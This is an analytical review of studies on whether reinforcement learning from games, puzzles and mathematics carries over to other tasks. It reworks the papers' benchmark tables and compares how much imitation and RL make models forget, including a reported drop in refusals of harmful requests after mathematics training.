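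The agent trained against Gemini learned the game, going from no wins to a 62.5% win rate. Its MMLU-Pro score rose almost as much as with self-play, but its mathematics performance got worse. Learning to play and to answer in the required format was therefore not enough to improve mathematics. One reason could be that self-play gives a stronger training signal, because it keeps the win rate near 50%, where rewards vary most, while an agent that always loses has no wins to reinforce. These are single runs, so the experiment needs repeating to confirm the difference.

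Most of the benefit of self-play on games can also be gained from mathematics training. On the same eight benchmarks, ordinary RL on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 12.0 points, and self-play raised it by 10.5. Training on mathematics and then with self-play raised it by 14.1 points, and the reverse order by 12.5, both well below the 22.5 points that the separate gains add up to. Some of the shortfall may be because further gains get harder as scores rise.

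Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer from games to mathematics to habits such as working through cases. A poker player holding the lowest card can reason that, when the opponent bets, folding loses one chip and calling loses two. In mathematics, the trained model solved m² + 2·3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, finding solutions at n = 3 and n = 5. GPT-4.1 found case analysis in 72% of late-training game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. These similar frequencies don't show that the habit came from the games, since listing cases is already a standard way to solve such problems.

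### Games for a model that reads images

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Snake and on a game of judging whether a pictured object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model trained on single decisions instead of whole games. In Snake, for instance, it saw a board and had to name the best and the worst next move. The study is therefore weaker evidence about multi-turn training than SPIRAL, but it has better controls. The table shows the results for Snake alone.

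| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | CLEVR+ (arithmetic about pictured blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Imitation on the same game data | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
| RL with random labels | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| RL with correct labels | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |

Random labels gave almost no gain, unlike the random rewards that helped Qwen2.5-Math, so the improvement depends on rewarding the right moves. But the general mathematics average, over three benchmarks, rose by only 1.7 points. Most of the gain is on CLEVR+, where several models trained on mathematical data from the same starting point also reached about 80. The game prompts also contain some mathematics, such as advice to find the nearest apple by adding horizontal and vertical distances. Without such advice, the average over the three groups was 59.5 instead of 62.3.

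The model trained on both games scored 50.6 in mathematics and 57.1 in geometry, and its score on college-level questions in other subjects rose from 45.7 to 47.7. General visual ability hardly changed. Xie and colleagues say their model beats MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That margin depends on one benchmark, Geometry3K, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8 and the untrained model 45.6. MM-Eureka does well on the other geometry test, so a fall this steep looks more like a problem with its answer format than a loss of geometric ability. Every model in these experiments comes from the same Qwen base, so the result may not hold for other base models.

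### Logic puzzles and small tests

Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, used GRPO to train a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, letter arithmetic such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The rewards cover the format, the intermediate steps and the final solution, and the puzzles get harder as the model improves. After the model trained on all seven, its average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 48.2. The paper reports this as 8.2%, which is the relative gain.

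The number of questions on each benchmark follows from the printed percentages and the usual sizes of these tests.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | +2 of 30 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 55.0 | +3 of 40 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 33.0 | 47.3 | +13 of 91 |
| Minerva | 26.5 | 24.3 | −6 of 272 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6 | 31.9 | −5 of 675 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 91.6 | −10 of 1,319 |
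| MATH | 66.3 | 67.3 | +46 of 5,000 |

The three smallest tests account for the whole rise in the average. If every question is weighted equally, the model gained 43 correct answers out of 7,427, or 0.6 points. The Gaokao gain is large enough to take seriously, but scores on this test vary widely, from 30.8 to 44.0 among models trained on a single kind of puzzle. Minerva scores fell for all eight trained models, which Wong and colleagues don't discuss. Their results are compatible with a small benefit on some kinds of problem but don't support a broad improvement in mathematics.

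### When games don't help

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simplified versions of Sokoban (6-by-6 boards) and Tetris (4-by-4 boards). These boards are small enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to make progress.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
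| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, one try | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, up to five tries | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.4 |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban training more than tripled the score on the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld but did not change the score on the text version. Better planning in general should have raised both scores, so it seems more likely that the agent learned to read layouts that resemble its training boards. The GSM8K score did not change, and the score on BIRD, a coding benchmark, fell by 5 to 8 points.

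GSM8K left little room for improvement, because the untrained model already solved nine problems in ten. But high starting scores can't fully explain why results differ between these studies, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged only 23.9 on SPIRAL's benchmarks before training and gained just 2 points. Whether the model had already been instruction-tuned fits the pattern better. Zhai and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained to search, and its MATH-500 score rose by less than a point. The closest thing to a direct comparison is SPIRAL's pair of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, where the base version gained 10.5 points and the instruction-tuned version gained 1.0.

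A base model often has the ability to solve a problem but does not reliably write out the solution and stop at an answer. Almost any successful RL run can teach it to do so, including one on games. An instruction-tuned model has already learned this, so its small gain is a better estimate of what training on games adds. Most agents start from instruction-tuned models, and for them the evidence supports an expected gain of perhaps a point or two.

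### From mathematics to other tasks

Much more research has tested the opposite direction, from mathematics to other tasks, because mathematics problems are plentiful and easy to grade. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 existing models with the models they were tuned from. RL-tuned models generally transferred more of their mathematics gain to other tasks than models tuned by imitation did.

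They then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B and the other with GRPO on the same problems, rewarding correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
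| ACPBench (questions about plans) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on every test here, and the imitation model lost ground on half of them. To express transfer as one number, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. They first calculate the average relative gain for a group g of benchmarks:

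ΔR(g) = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index is 100 × ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics). A value of 50 means the relative gain on the other tasks was half that in mathematics, and a negative value means performance on the other tasks got worse.

Low starting scores can dominate this index. For the RL model, the index for other reasoning tasks is about 84 when calculated from the printed scores (the paper gives 79.6), and 87% of the relative gain behind it comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7. Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model on ACPBench and got 54.3. Using their starting score and changing nothing else lowers the index from 84 to 14. This mixes two test setups, but it shows how much the index depends on one doubtful baseline. The index also tends to be higher for models that learn little mathematics. A second imitation model, trained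 on solutions without long reasoning, made a much smaller gain in mathematics and received an index of 741.5.

The individual scores are therefore more informative, and they show a real advantage for RL over imitation in programming and instruction following. The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret, because a 14-billion-parameter model that correctly answers only 10% of questions about a short passage is probably not giving its answers in the expected format.

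In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 published RL-trained models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other domains, while a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.1 points in coding and lost 23.3 in other domains.

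Published models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training domain. To isolate it, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with identical GRPO settings on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that require subject knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither carried over to law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge questions did help with mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the structure of the reasoning, since mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while legal and medical questions require judgment about incomplete information. That doesn't explain why training on knowledge questions helps with mathematics and code but not the reverse. Repeating the experiment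 with another RL algorithm, longer training and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct led to the same overall conclusion.

The two papers disagree because they used different starting models and different tests. Hu and colleagues mostly selected starting models that could already follow basic instructions, and their experiment began with one that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Huan and colleagues began with a pretrained base model, which had more to gain from learning to answer at all. Among the tests, programming and planning are closer to mathematics than contract law is.

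### The same mathematics, two models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the mathematics problems from Huan's project. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Google had already tuned Gemma to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model was a base model.

| Benchmark | Qwen, before → after RL | Gemma, before → after RL |
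|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Science | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

This is consistent with their theory that RL reweights existing strategies, but the two models differ in both family and earlier tuning. Training Qwen's instruction-tuned version on the same problems would separate the effects of these two differences.

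Some of the differences are also small. Cheng and colleagues tested GPQA-Diamond twice, with 3 answers per question for the table above and with 1,024 for their study of coverage. The second test used a slightly higher sampling temperature and a shorter length limit. Qwen gained 4.9 points in the first test and 9.3 in the second, while Gemma lost 2.2 points in the first and 0.4 in the second. Mathematics training clearly helped Qwen with science questions, but there is little evidence that it harmed Gemma.

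ToolUse is the benchmark closest to an agent's work. Its reported scores are consistent with a test of 97 questions, which would mean that Qwen lost about 8 correct answers and Gemma gained about 9. Both changes are too small to show whether mathematics training helps or hurts tool use. In ACPBench, the model answers questions about actions and plans but doesn't carry them out. Neither these tests nor those in the other two papers measure how mathematics training affects an agent's success over many turns.

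More mathematics training doesn't bring predictable gains elsewhere either. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, including one in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time the computing C is multiplied by a given factor:

R(C) = R₀ + B · log(C / C_ref)

Training then continued to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. Mathematics scores stayed close to the forecasts, but programming and planning scores deviated more, so a developer can't safely extrapolate transfer from an early checkpoint.

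### What imitation and RL damage

Training a model to imitate demonstrations often weakens its general abilities, even when the demonstrations are good. Imitating winning game records from Qwen3-32B lowered the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 2.1 points and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by 2.4, whereas self-play raised both. Imitation on Snake lowered the image-reading model's mathematics score by almost 10 points. But the three base models gained from imitating the game records, probably because they also learned to write organized reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about a point.

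RL should forget less because it trains a model on its own outputs. Suppose a base model solves a training problem on a fraction p of its attempts. The smallest change that makes it succeed every time is to remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. The KL divergence between the new model and the old one on this problem is then

KL = log(1/p)

This limit is 1.4 if the model already succeeds a quarter of the time, and 4.6 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Imitation has no such limit, because the demonstration may be something the model would almost never write. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token demonstration a probability of 0.5, a model that reproduces it exactly every time has a divergence of 1,000 × log 2, or about 693. In practice, imitation training stops well short of exact reproduction, but it moves the model toward it.

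Cheng and colleagues add a second reason: RL rewards every method that solves a problem, while imitation strengthens only the one the teacher used. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra, by drawing a diagram or by checking every case. If the teacher uses algebra, their theory predicts that a model trained by imitation for long enough will lose the other two methods. It would then fail a new task that needs a diagram, while the RL model could still solve it. The theory also predicts that imitation does less harm when teacher and student are alike. In their experiment, demonstrations from Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's score on every benchmark outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model trained on them improved on several. They also cite *Retaining by Doing* (2026), which identifies training on a model's own outputs as a major reason RL causes less forgetting.

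Measurements of Huan and colleagues' models fit this account. On IFEval, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after imitation without long reasoning. They also counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently in replies to a request for a resignation email. There were 14 in the RL model's reply and 158 in the reply from a model trained to imitate long reasoning, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm" that are unnecessary for planning a short email. The raw counts overstate the contrast because longer replies give more chances for a mismatch.

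Some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected form. After imitation, both of Cheng and colleagues' models scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, where random yes-or-no answers would earn about half the marks. They also scored 0 on the Science benchmark, which cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, and these models had learned to reason at length. The damage was much smaller on two tests that compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so that the model doesn't have to write anything. Gemma fell from 76.5 to 67.4 on MC-TACO and from 39.2 to 34.3 on HEAD-QA, a test of medical knowledge, and Qwen didn't fall on either. A user would still find the model less useful, but brief further training might restore abilities that seem to have been lost.

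The comparison between imitation and RL isn't perfectly fair either. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for imitation, and their imitation model learned far more mathematics, scoring 63.0 on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1 for the RL model. More learning of any kind tends to disturb more of the model. Huan's experiment is better evidence for an advantage of RL itself, because the two methods reached similar mathematics scores and RL still did much less damage.

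### RL forgets too

The divergence argument applies only to the problems in the training set. The same weights also produce the model's answers to everything else, and the reward doesn't penalize the model if those answers get worse. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base got worse at following instructions and at refusing harmful requests, while Gemma changed much less.

| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen, mathematics RL | Qwen, mathematics and coding RL | Gemma before | Gemma, mathematics RL |
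|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

Losses of this kind matter to safety evaluators because nothing in the training data concerned harmful requests. But they aren't inevitable. The RL model in Huan's experiment started from the same base model and was trained on much the same problems, and its IFEval score rose slightly. The two runs differed in length and test settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

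Replay is a common remedy for forgetting. It mixes general tasks into the new training so that updates that harm old abilities also lose reward. Results from Cheng and colleagues' third Qwen model partly show how selective this protection may be. Adding coding problems to the mathematics training raised the model's CodeContests score from 23.6 to 30.2 and, less predictably, its AIME 2024 score from 33.1 to 46.2. It also reversed about half of the decline in refusals. But instruction following fell by another 3 points, and ToolUse fell from 22.7 to 20.6. Coding problems evidently don't replace general data, so a developer who wants an agent to keep following instructions or refusing harmful requests should include tasks that test those abilities directly.
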